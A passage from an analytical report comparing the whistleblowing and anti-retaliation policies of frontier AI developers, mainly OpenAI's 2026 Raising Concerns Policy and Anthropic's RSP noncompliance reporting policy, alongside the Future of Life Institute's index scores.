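- Five on oversight of the system include performance statistics, staff training, secure records and certification by an outside auditor.
- Four on AI cover reports about breaches of safety frameworks, deception of regulators or evaluators and poor risk management, as well as reports made to outside AI safety bodies.

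The institute averages the criteria within each group and then averages the five groups. The table gives the overall scores from both editions and the group scores from July 2026.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Channels | Protection | Investigation | Oversight | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
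| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top four companies scored far above the rest, but the order of the top three means very little. The institute gave Google DeepMind 10 on each of the four AI criteria but published a group score of 9 for them. A group score of 10 would raise the company's overall score to 5.8 and put it ahead of Anthropic.

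A company can also score zero because the institute gives no points where it has no information. One that trains its investigators but does not say so scores the same as one that never trains them. This probably explains some of the zeros for oversight, where only Meta scored any points, for its training programme. Employees deciding whether to report still have reason to worry about these gaps, since they often know no more than the institute does.

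Changes in scores over time need even more caution. In 2026 Google DeepMind told the institute that nothing had changed since the previous year and skipped the detailed questions, but its score rose from 4.9 to 5.6. Its mark for confidentiality rose from 2 to 8 and its mark for protecting investigators from 0 to 8, while its mark for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0. The graders most likely read the same answers differently, and if so, a change of less than a point could be noise.

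Some improvements do reflect new text. OpenAI's score for investigations rose from 2 to 6, mainly because the institute gave it full marks for acknowledging reports and giving feedback on time. Meta's overall score more than doubled after it described its policy in the survey; its 2025 entry had relied on public documents. Meta received full marks for protecting reports about breaches of its safety framework, although it told the institute it was still developing procedures for such reports.

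### The letter's principles in the scores

Several of the 29 criteria correspond to demands in the 2024 letter. The closest match to the letter's fourth principle is protection for responsible disclosure to the media when other channels have failed or the public is in clear danger. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 10 each on this criterion. In July 2026 Google DeepMind kept its 10, OpenAI fell to 5 and Anthropic to 0.

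Anthropic's earlier mark was based on its survey answers because it had not yet published a policy, while its new mark is based on the published text. Its unpublished general policy may contain the missing protection. Still, the drop from 10 to 0 is a reason to distrust high marks that nobody can check against a document, such as Google DeepMind's 10.

On the second principle, only Anthropic received full marks for anonymous two-way reporting in July 2026. Mistral scored 2, and every other company scored 0. OpenAI's zero is hard to explain, since AIWI had listed anonymous two-way communication as a strength of OpenAI's 2024 policy, and OpenAI told the institute that it still offered anonymous reporting with technical protections.

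The institute's criteria only partly cover the first principle. The institute gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind 9 out of 10 for stating that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI received 7 and Meta 0. No criterion specifically addresses whether a company may cancel a whistleblower's shares or exclude her from a tender offer. A company could therefore score 10 while keeping the power over equity that caused the dispute at OpenAI.

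### Who the graders are, and what they can see

The institute also compiled known cases of retaliation, restrictive agreements and safety-related departures, and gave them to a panel of seven outside experts along with the policy scores. The panel gave each company a letter grade for governance and accountability, though not every member graded every subject. In July 2026 Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D-. The other four companies failed. The grades also reflect company structure, and each expert chose how much weight to give each part.

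Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Their strongest example was Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a critical memoir. The reviewers' grades are therefore a better guide to conduct than the policy scores, but they depend on cases that became public, so a company whose employees are too frightened to complain could have a clean record.

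The people and organisations that judge these policies are also advocates, and they are closely connected. The Future of Life Institute signed AIWI's campaign. Russell endorsed the 2024 letter, signed the campaign and sits on the index's panel. The panel also includes the founder of Encode, another signatory. AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies and later used the index's data in its own review of OpenAI, so when AIWI and the institute agree, their findings are not independent. The institute also has its own policy aims, and elsewhere in the index it considers whether companies endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence development until scientists agree that it is safe.

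The scores may still be right. The institute publishes its criteria, its evidence and most of the companies' answers, so readers can check individual marks and find errors. It also admits it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

Better evidence would have to come from the companies. The institute's standard for a healthy reporting culture includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the previous 24 months. AIWI's Level 2 would add figures on what happened to people who made reports. AIWI says no major AI company publishes such figures.

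## OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI has published more of its whistleblowing rules than any other frontier developer. It released a three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements (OpenAI, 2024), and replaced it with a 13-page version dated 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Under the new version, a report of misconduct leads to an investigation with deadlines, while a concern about the safety of OpenAI's technology leads to a review that has no deadlines and that OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation.

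### What changed after 2024

Under the 2024 version, staff could take a concern to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The company promised a "fair, accurate, and timely investigation process" for alleged misconduct but set no time limits. People who gave their names might hear about the result "on a case-by-case basis".

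That version addressed AI safety only by allowing staff to report violations of laws, regulations or company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. OpenAI classed objections to a product launch or research plan as concerns about "business or policy decisions" and referred them to the team responsible for the subject. If an engineer thought a launch was dangerous but could not point to a broken rule, her concern could therefore go to the people planning the launch.

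In the 2026 version, OpenAI defined misconduct, AI safety concerns and retaliation, put its Compliance team in charge of coordinating reports, and set deadlines for misconduct cases. The last four pages are an appendix of special terms for the European Union, India, Ireland, Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

The 2026 version omits some useful provisions of the 2024 version, including a ban on staff trying to identify a colleague who had used the Integrity Line anonymously. The 2024 version also explicitly protected people who reported in good faith "even if the concern later turns out to be unsubstantiated", while the new one only implies this in its definition of good faith. OpenAI previously described a process for escalating certain kinds of concern directly to the board's Audit Committee, but now says only that it "may" notify the committee, depending on how serious the allegations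 are. Another deletion helps employees. OpenAI no longer asks them not to carry out their own review, a request that could have been a problem for an engineer who wanted to gather test records before reporting.

No later revision is known, and OpenAI's web page for the policy still carried the January text in July 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company added another internal process for reporting safety issues in September 2026. On the same day, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which deals with tracking, investigating and disclosing worrying behaviour by its models. The framework's stated subject does not include how the company treats people who report such behaviour.

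### Who and what the policy covers

The policy applies to employees, interns, agents, the "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. Under a footnote, members of the extended workforce are to raise concerns first with the company that employs them, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. That company then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". A contractor who tests models may therefore have to raise a concern first with an employer that depends on OpenAI for business.

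The policy's general definition omits former employees. The European appendix adds them, along with job applicants, shareholders and several other groups, where EU whistleblower law requires it. The omission elsewhere matters because the people OpenAI threatened with losing their equity in 2024 were departing employees.

The 2026 version covers a much wider range of safety concerns than its predecessor. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Its examples include gaps in testing, insufficient safeguards and new risks from a model's abilities. A concern can qualify even if nobody has broken a law or a company rule. In 2025 OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that its policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns even when no specific policy had been violated, although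 the text then in force did not mention such concerns.

In the same survey, OpenAI did not indicate that its policy explicitly covered misleading communications about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public, and the 2026 examples do not include them either. A false statement to a regulator would probably count as misconduct because it may break the law, but an employee who thinks OpenAI has misled a private evaluator would have to find a law or company policy that forbids it, or argue that the deception is itself a safety risk.

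OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action taken because a person used their rights under the policy, or taken to discourage people from raising concerns in good faith. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, harassment, reduced responsibilities and a pattern of deliberate isolation. The policy also protects people who help a colleague report, take part in an investigation or refuse to join in misconduct. Anyone who retaliates may face discipline, including dismissal.

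Under the policy, "honest feedback or performance management" does not count as retaliation. OpenAI needs some such exception, because otherwise reporting a concern could shield an employee from any later criticism of their work. But a manager can disguise punishment as performance management, and the policy offers no test for telling the two apart, such as comparing the employee's reviews before and after the report.

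OpenAI's policy defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that an AI safety concern needs further attention. A reporter can meet this standard without proof, and even if she turns out to be wrong. The policy does not protect reports that the person knows to be false or misleading. Someone who sincerely believes in a danger that others find far-fetched has not acted in bad faith as OpenAI defines it, but she may not meet its definition of good faith either. AI researchers disagree widely about which dangers are plausible, so her protection could depend heavily on who judges whether her belief was reasonable, and the policy does not assign that decision to anyone.

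### Anonymity on the Integrity Line

The Compliance team manages the Integrity Line, which accepts oral and written reports. Investigators can send questions to anonymous reporters or ask to meet them, and reporters can decline without revealing who they are. OpenAI states that it cannot access the metadata that could identify them. This is a stronger assurance than a promise not to look, though employees have to trust that it is true. The Integrity Line falls short of what the signatories of the 2024 open letter wanted, because reports go to Compliance and not directly to the board or anyone outside the company.

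Even on an anonymous hotline, the details of a report can identify the person who made it. If only four people knew that a team had skipped a test, a detailed account of it points to those four. The ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters was useful in this situation. Since its removal, only the general rule against retaliation discourages a manager from guessing who made the report.

People who report under their own names get less detailed protection. OpenAI promises to share their information with a limited number of people on a "strict need-to-know basis" but does not list those people. It promises only in the European appendix not to reveal a reporter's identity to anyone beyond authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent, except where the law requires disclosure.

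### The two procedures

The category into which a report falls determines almost everything that follows.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, retaliation, intentional breaches of AI safety policies | Unsafe model behaviour, weak safeguards, noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework |
| Who handles it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Compliance, with subject experts |
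| Question to settle | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No deadline |
| Progress report | Within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances | No deadline |
| Check for retaliation | Possible 30 to 45 days after closure, for certain concerns | None specified |
| Board committee that may hear of it | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |

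In a misconduct case, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and then assigns the report to a team. An investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy. The investigator discusses the findings with colleagues such as human resources staff, then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". The policy does not specify whether that manager can reject the findings, or who takes the manager's place when the accused is the chief executive. Once the matter is resolved, OpenAI informs the person who reported it and shares as much about the outcome as privacy and legal duties allow.

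The later check for retaliation is optional. OpenAI writes that it "may" contact people who report concerns such as retaliation, discrimination, harassment or a hostile workplace. The list is open-ended, so Compliance could also check on an engineer who reported a safety problem, but OpenAI does not commit to doing so.

When someone raises an AI safety concern, the Compliance team consults subject-matter experts and decides what should happen next. It may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making. Or it may take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on severe risks), or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI commits to telling the reporter when the review ends and, more generally, to communicating outcomes "to the extent appropriate".

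### Breaches of the Preparedness Framework

It is hardest to tell which of the two procedures applies in what is probably the most important case, a breach of OpenAI's own safety framework. The policy gives "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as its first example of an AI safety concern, but it also classes intentional violations of OpenAI's AI safety policies as misconduct. An engineer who discovers that her team released a model before finishing the required tests usually knows what happened but not why. Her report should lead to an investigation if the team skipped the tests deliberately, since that is misconduct, but it is only a safety concern if the team misread the rules.

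Finding out whether someone acted deliberately normally takes an investigation, so OpenAI would need the result of an investigation to know whether to open one. Compliance could avoid this by treating every credible report of a breach as possible misconduct until it has established whether the breach was deliberate. The misconduct procedure supports this reading because it applies to credible allegations of a "potential" policy violation, but the text does not require this reading.

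OpenAI makes a different promise in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Any employee may use the Raising Concerns Policy to report a potential violation of the framework or a concern about how the company is implementing it. OpenAI commits to "track and appropriately investigate" potential noncompliance and to take proportionate corrective action when it substantiates a report. The clause does not require the violation to be intentional. It links to the 2024 policy, which was in effect at the time and under which a breach of a company safety rule was plainly misconduct.

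The January 2026 rewrite therefore seems to have weakened the promise for unintentional breaches. A company lawyer could argue that "appropriately investigate" can include a review by Compliance and outside specialists or internal experts. But an employee who reads only the framework would expect an investigation, while one who reads only the Raising Concerns Policy would expect a review without deadlines.

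OpenAI may yet remove the inconsistency. In May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the document, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but no replacement is known.

### From Compliance to the board

Compliance can escalate a safety concern to people with expertise, but most of them answer to the chief executive. OpenAI's leadership, which the Preparedness Framework defines as the chief executive or their designee, appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The group reviews test results, judges whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and recommends safeguards. Leadership makes the final decision, including whether to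 accept the remaining risk, and can act without the group's participation.

The group may also have a conflict of interest in some complaints. If the engineer's concern is that the group approved a release on inadequate evidence, its members would be reviewing their own judgement. The misconduct procedure includes a check for such conflicts, but the procedure for AI safety concerns does not.

The Safety and Security Committee has more independence, because the board can overrule the chief executive by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. The committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. By May 2026 it belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new AI laws. But the Raising Concerns Policy gives employees no direct route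 to the committee. Compliance decides whether to escalate a concern "as appropriate", and the policy lists no kind of concern that must reach the board.

Two other provisions could help the engineer. Under the Preparedness Framework, employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. She could use this to check her suspicion before reporting it. The Frontier Governance Framework lists "employee escalation" among the ways OpenAI may detect an incident that a model has already caused. Response teams then look for the root cause and decide whether to notify the authorities. But that document does not mention the Raising Concerns Policy, so an employee has to infer that the promise against retaliation also covers this route.

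### Regulators, evaluators and journalists

Staff can report to an outside authority at any time without notifying OpenAI, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate against them for doing so in good faith. This reverses the consent requirement that whistleblowers alleged in their 2024 complaint to the SEC. Outside authorities include regulators, law enforcement, Congress and any other government body that enforces laws or may lawfully receive reports. OpenAI gives the California Attorney General's hotline as one place to report breaches of the state's frontier AI law and potentially catastrophic safety issues.

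The wording on documents became more restrictive. Under the 2024 policy, OpenAI did not prohibit anyone from providing "documents or other information" to a government agency. The 2026 version leaves staff free to "report concerns", but its list of misconduct includes taking OpenAI's documents outside its IT system "unless protected by law". An employee who wants to give a regulator a test report, rather than just describe it, now has to know what the law protects, and most engineers would need a lawyer to tell them.

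Neither a private evaluator nor a journalist is an outside authority. The policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct, but OpenAI's researchers have to share information with the outside safety organisations they work with. An employee is authorised to send an evaluator the data her job requires her to send. It is less clear whether she is authorised to add, without asking anyone, that she thinks the company has withheld a worrying result. The policy does not specify who can authorise a disclosure, whether approval has to be in writing, or whether a general instruction to cooperate is enough.

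This uncertainty became important in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, while the researchers said they were dismissed for being outspoken about safety. The open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) urged the company to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". In November OpenAI announced that four such organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would carry out assessments inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a part on employee discussions, which may give staff an authorised way to speak to these four. Whether staff could speak to any other evaluator would still depend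 on the general rule.

The policy is clearer about journalists, at least where confidential information is involved. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it forbids, citing the technology's implications for national security. The ban applies to current and former employees but does not override their right to make protected disclosures. An employee who gives a newspaper a confidential test report therefore risks dismissal under the policy, however serious the danger, unless a law protects her.

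An employee who criticises OpenAI in public without revealing anything confidential has not made an unauthorised disclosure, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it used non-disparagement clauses only in mutual agreements. The policy is less clear about whether its promise against retaliation covers her. One sentence forbids retaliation against "anyone who raises concerns in good faith" and does not limit whom they can tell. But the definition of retaliation refers to rights exercised under the policy, and the policy creates no right to speak to the press.

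In the appendix, OpenAI acknowledges an exception in Europe, where EU law may protect disclosure to the media or civil society if an earlier report produced no appropriate action in time, if the danger to the public interest is imminent or manifest, or if a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence. An OpenAI engineer in Dublin might therefore be able to lawfully give a newspaper information that a colleague in San Francisco could be fired for disclosing.

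In the institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI chose the highest option, "Full", when asked whether its policy protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups if internal channels fail. But its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. The policy itself never offered the broader protection, so the lower mark the institute gave OpenAI for media disclosure in 2026 looks more like a correction than evidence that the company had become stricter.

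### The silence on equity

The 2026 policy does not mention equity, vesting or tender offers, although the dispute that preceded it was mainly about equity. OpenAI's definition of retaliation is still broad enough that cancelling an employee's shares or excluding them from a tender offer because they reported a concern would be an "adverse action". OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its ban on retaliation covered reductions in compensation or benefits.

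The policy's general ban on retaliation leaves the hardest cases open. Outside Europe, it does not cover former employees, who may still depend on OpenAI to sell their vested equity. The policy also provides no remedy for retaliation. A manager who retaliates may face discipline, but OpenAI does not promise to reinstate a wrongly dismissed employee or compensate her for the unvested shares she forfeited. OpenAI separately promised in May 2024 not to cancel vested units, which addresses one of these dangers, but the policy makes no commitment on the others.

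### AIWI's assessment and OpenAI's case for discussion

AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy with specialists, including the convenor of the ISO guideline on whistleblowing, and had sent OpenAI its recommendations. In a preliminary assessment on 27 January 2026, it found that the new version significantly or partially addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical: a central role for Compliance in place of the legal team, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and deadlines for replying to people who report concerns. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so the count does not show how much they influenced the policy.

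The third improvement is smaller than the assessment suggests. AIWI credits the policy with an acknowledgement within 2 business days and an update within 30, but OpenAI includes both only in its procedure for misconduct reports. People with concerns about dangerous AI, whom AIWI most wants to help, get neither unless they also allege misconduct.

AIWI found five broad gaps, besides several duties under California law that the text does not expressly accept:

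- **Independence.** It is unclear how far Compliance is independent of the legal team, human resources and the executives.
- **Appeal.** A reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no described way to challenge it or take it to the Safety and Security Committee.
- **Enforceability.** OpenAI does not use binding language for its promises beyond what statutes already require, or tell staff that these promises may be voluntary. It also does not rule out using attorney-client privilege to keep discussions of a report secret in a later lawsuit.
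- **Confidentiality.** The requirement of consent before revealing a reporter's identity appears only in the European appendix.
- **Monitoring.** The policy describes no performance measures and no regular reports on the system to the board, staff or public.

AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down. There is some evidence that it does so for independence. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI stated that its whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without management's approval. That would be a substantial safeguard, but neither version of the policy contains it, and an employee in a dispute could hardly rely on a survey answer about a policy that OpenAI has since replaced. Good practice alone cannot make the policy's promises enforceable, and OpenAI did not add a clause giving the policy priority over a conflicting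 employment contract, an issue two members of Congress had raised in 2024.

OpenAI keeps most safety disagreements out of a formal process. It argues that researchers often do best to raise such concerns in research, product development and launch discussions, because evaluating them can require a lot of context. It adds that many are disagreements between people acting in good faith, and that no procedure will satisfy everyone. It says staff who dislike a decision should ask whether the people responsible meant well, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If they did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

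Much of this is sensible, because whether a safeguard is strong enough is a technical judgement that an investigator trained to find fraud has no special ability to make. Researchers might also object to launches less often if every objection opened a case against a colleague. Korbak and colleagues partly support OpenAI's description of its culture, because they recall being able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly. But they also feared that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to do the same, and informal discussion is little help to an employee who is afraid to start it.

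The argument is weaker when the complaint concerns a broken commitment. If executives chose to release the model before the required tests were finished, their decision would still pass OpenAI's test for a safety review as long as the right people made it with complete information. Compliance could then close the engineer's report even though the company had not followed its own framework. OpenAI could keep handling technical disagreements informally and still guarantee that any credible report of a breach, intentional or not, receives an investigation with a deadline and a right of appeal to the Safety and Security Committee.

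## Anthropic's policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy

In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic commits to investigate employees' reports that it has broken the framework, whether or not the breach was deliberate. OpenAI's policy leaves it unclear whether OpenAI makes the same commitment. A separate document, the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, explains how to report. Anthropic published it in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. It applies only to breaches of the RSP, and the company's general whistleblowing policy remains unpublished.

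### How the promise entered the RSP

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to creating a reporting policy that allowed anonymous feedback and had "an appropriate reporting chain". Anthropic had to have the policy in place by the time it reached AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter safeguards for models that could greatly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

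Anthropic met that deadline at least a year early. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, posted shortly before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic announced that employees could now report concerns anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the RSP. When readers asked to see the policy, an employee replied that the text meant little compared with whether staff used and upheld it, and that publishing internal documents took time and invited misreadings. One reader objected that a company could make the same announcements and still have a weak or fake system. Anthropic's staff could already read the policy, so keeping it private for another year and a half mainly prevented outsiders from checking it.

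Meanwhile, the promise in the RSP became more detailed. The current wording first appeared in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and is unchanged in version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Not specified | The Responsible Scaling Officer | A choice that includes the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer |
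| Reports about the officer | Not specified | A route to one or more board members | At least one recipient is a board member |
| Retaliation | Not mentioned | A separate policy will protect reporters | Anthropic will protect reporters |
| What the board hears | Quarterly report on how the RSP is working, including deficiencies | Regular updates on substantial cases and overall trends | Quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of substantiated ones that involve a material safety risk |
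| What the public hears | No commitment | Periodic information on internal reports | Anthropic "may" announce the most serious substantiated cases |

The 2026 wording is better for employees because they no longer have to send a report to the officer, and the board now hears about reports that the company did not substantiate. Under the 2025 wording, an officer who dismissed a complaint too quickly might never have had to tell the board about it.

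Anthropic also reduced outside scrutiny by dropping two commitments: to publish periodic information on internal reports, and to tell the Long-Term Benefit Trust about failures to carry out the RSP. The trust is a body outside management that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. In 2023 it was to receive the same quarterly report as the board. It now gets briefings on risk and on the company's plans, but the clause on noncompliance mentions only the board.

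Anthropic's promise not to retaliate against staff who report breaches is part of the RSP, which makes it harder to weaken quietly. The board must approve any change to the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the RSP's main procedures. Because the RSP forbids retaliation, staff can report retaliation as a breach too. But the RSP is a voluntary policy, so it doesn't give employees a right they can enforce in court.

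### The severance agreements

In the RSP, Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that "could impede or discourage" employees, job candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause in an agreement it offers must not prevent someone from raising such concerns or revealing that the clause exists. This commitment probably dates from version 2.0 of October 2024, because it was in place by May 2025 and the change log lists nothing similar between those dates.

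In mid-2024, a few months before that version, a critic alleged on LessWrong that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June.

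McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. This is an important difference from OpenAI, which told former staff that they could lose pay they had already earned. Someone who refused to sign at Anthropic lost a severance payment that they had not yet earned. But companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so the clause would have applied to people who were likely to have concerns to disclose, such as someone dismissed after raising a safety concern.

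McCandlish first described some of Anthropic's earlier non-disparagement agreements as "unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed. One signer replied that his agreement explicitly barred him from discussing its terms or its existence. In a follow-up, McCandlish no longer disputed this. He wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", and that everyone who had signed one could now talk about it.

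Anthropic promised not to enforce old agreements against people who wanted to raise safety concerns, but it did not announce a general release from those agreements. It invited anyone worried about their agreement to email human resources. The person who had described his agreement as explicit later reported that Anthropic had released him from it entirely. It is not known whether anyone else was released. In late 2025 Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its agreements contained no clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI safety concerns.

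Under the RSP's commitment, Anthropic could still ask a departing employee not to criticise its management or business dealings. The RSP does not define a safety concern, so an engineer who wanted to say that executives had misled investors about a model's reliability might have to argue that this was one. The commitment also does not cover confidentiality agreements, so she might still be unable to publish a document that proved her claim.

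### Making a report

Under the revised reporting policy, an employee can report by email or through a hotline, which is run by an outside firm and accepts anonymous reports. She can also make an informal inquiry, which does not count as a report. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a first reading of the policy's December version, identifies the firm as NAVEX. In 2024, people could reach the hotline from a personal device, even after leaving the company, and received a password that let them return to answer questions.

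The Responsible Scaling Officer investigates reports by default, but the reporting employee can name another senior leader instead. The company then documents the report and its findings, corrects any breaches it has substantiated, and includes the case in its quarterly update to the board.

Anthropic's February changes to the policy included the inquiry route, more reporting channels and adjustments to fit the new RSP (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic gave employees the revised policy that month and published it on 24 March. The inquiry route is useful because the RSP is long and Anthropic changed it five times between February and July 2026. An engineer who sees something odd may not know whether it breaks a rule, and asking is easier than accusing a colleague.

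An employee who asks about a possible breach without reporting it gives up some safeguards. Under the RSP, Anthropic's duties to investigate, keep a record and inform the board begin when it receives a report, and it promises protection to "reporters". If the person who answers her inquiry wrongly assures her that nothing is amiss, the matter may end without the board learning of it. Anthropic could prevent this by also recording inquiries and telling the board how many there were.

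The RSP requires Anthropic to investigate "promptly" but sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. This allows time for hard technical cases, but the person who reported the breach has no date after which they can say that the process has failed. The RSP also does not commit Anthropic to telling them the outcome or letting them appeal.

It is also unclear who besides staff the policy covers. According to AIWI, it is written for employees and board members but seems to also cover research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. AIWI wanted to clarify this before assessing the policy in depth. If it does cover these groups, an outside tester who noticed a breach could report it directly to Anthropic, whereas many of OpenAI's contractors must go through their own employers.

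Anthropic redacted parts of the published policy. Some redactions, such as the address of a hotline, would be harmless. But the redactions prevent outsiders from comparing the whole text with what employees see, which matters because the policy's legal force may depend on a single sentence.

### What counts as a breach

An employee can use this policy only to report possible breaches of the RSP. The RSP covers catastrophic risks, which Anthropic describes as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence. A researcher who thinks a chatbot harms vulnerable teenagers, or who discovers fraud, would need another channel.

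The range of reportable breaches also changes whenever Anthropic rewrites the RSP. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic committed to restrict the release and further development of a model if it could not show that the required safeguards were in place. An engineer who saw Anthropic release such a model anyway would have had an obvious breach to report. In February 2026, the company replaced much of this with duties to assess risks and explain its reasoning. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, sets safety goals that are "not hard commitments", and recommends industry-wide standards that it does not promise to meet if other developers do not.

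Suppose the engineer learns that Anthropic has switched off a safeguard described in its last Risk Report. Under Anthropic's current rules, the company must either keep its practices in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. Switching off the safeguard might therefore not be a breach, provided Anthropic discloses it afterwards. If nobody was tracking the change, she could still report that, but it would be a much less serious complaint.

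Some firm rules remain, and a breach of them could be serious:

- If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report.
- If it decides that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.
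- If it leads its competitors clearly and has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, it must delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

Most of these rules depend on Anthropic's judgement of what a model can do or how far ahead of its competitors the company is. So an employee reporting a breach may have to show that Anthropic reached the wrong conclusion, not just that it skipped a required step.

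Under the RSP, Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the report. The policy relies on employees to check these redactions. The company says many of them will see the unredacted report and can object if the public version hides too much. In July 2026 it reduced the number who must see the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because some information was too sensitive to share so widely. That minimum is less than 4 per cent of the company's roughly 5,300 people. The remaining staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted copy and may not know what is missing.

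### The unpublished general policy

Concerns outside the RSP fall under other policies. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* web page describes three internal channels for safety concerns, including the RSP channel. In its survey response, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged a non-public whistleblowing policy and said it expected to share more "in the near future". Within weeks, it published the RSP policy but not the general whistleblowing policy.

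By Anthropic's account, its full rules go much further than the published document. In the same survey, it told the Future of Life Institute that staff could report credible safety concerns even if no specific policy had been broken, pressure to suppress such concerns, and misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public. It also chose the highest option for protecting people who go to regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. If the general policy contains all this, it covers more than OpenAI's. But OpenAI chose the same option on outside disclosure and its published policy did not support that answer, so there is good reason to want to see the text of Anthropic's policy.

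Having two policies also makes reporting harder. An engineer who believes that Anthropic hid a test result may be reporting a breach of the RSP, a false statement to a regulator, or both. She has to choose a channel before anyone has established the facts, and her choice may affect who handles the report. AIWI found the relationship between the policies "a bit confusing". Anthropic could solve much of this by promising to give reports sent to the wrong channel the same protection and forward them to the right one.

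### An officer who investigates their own work

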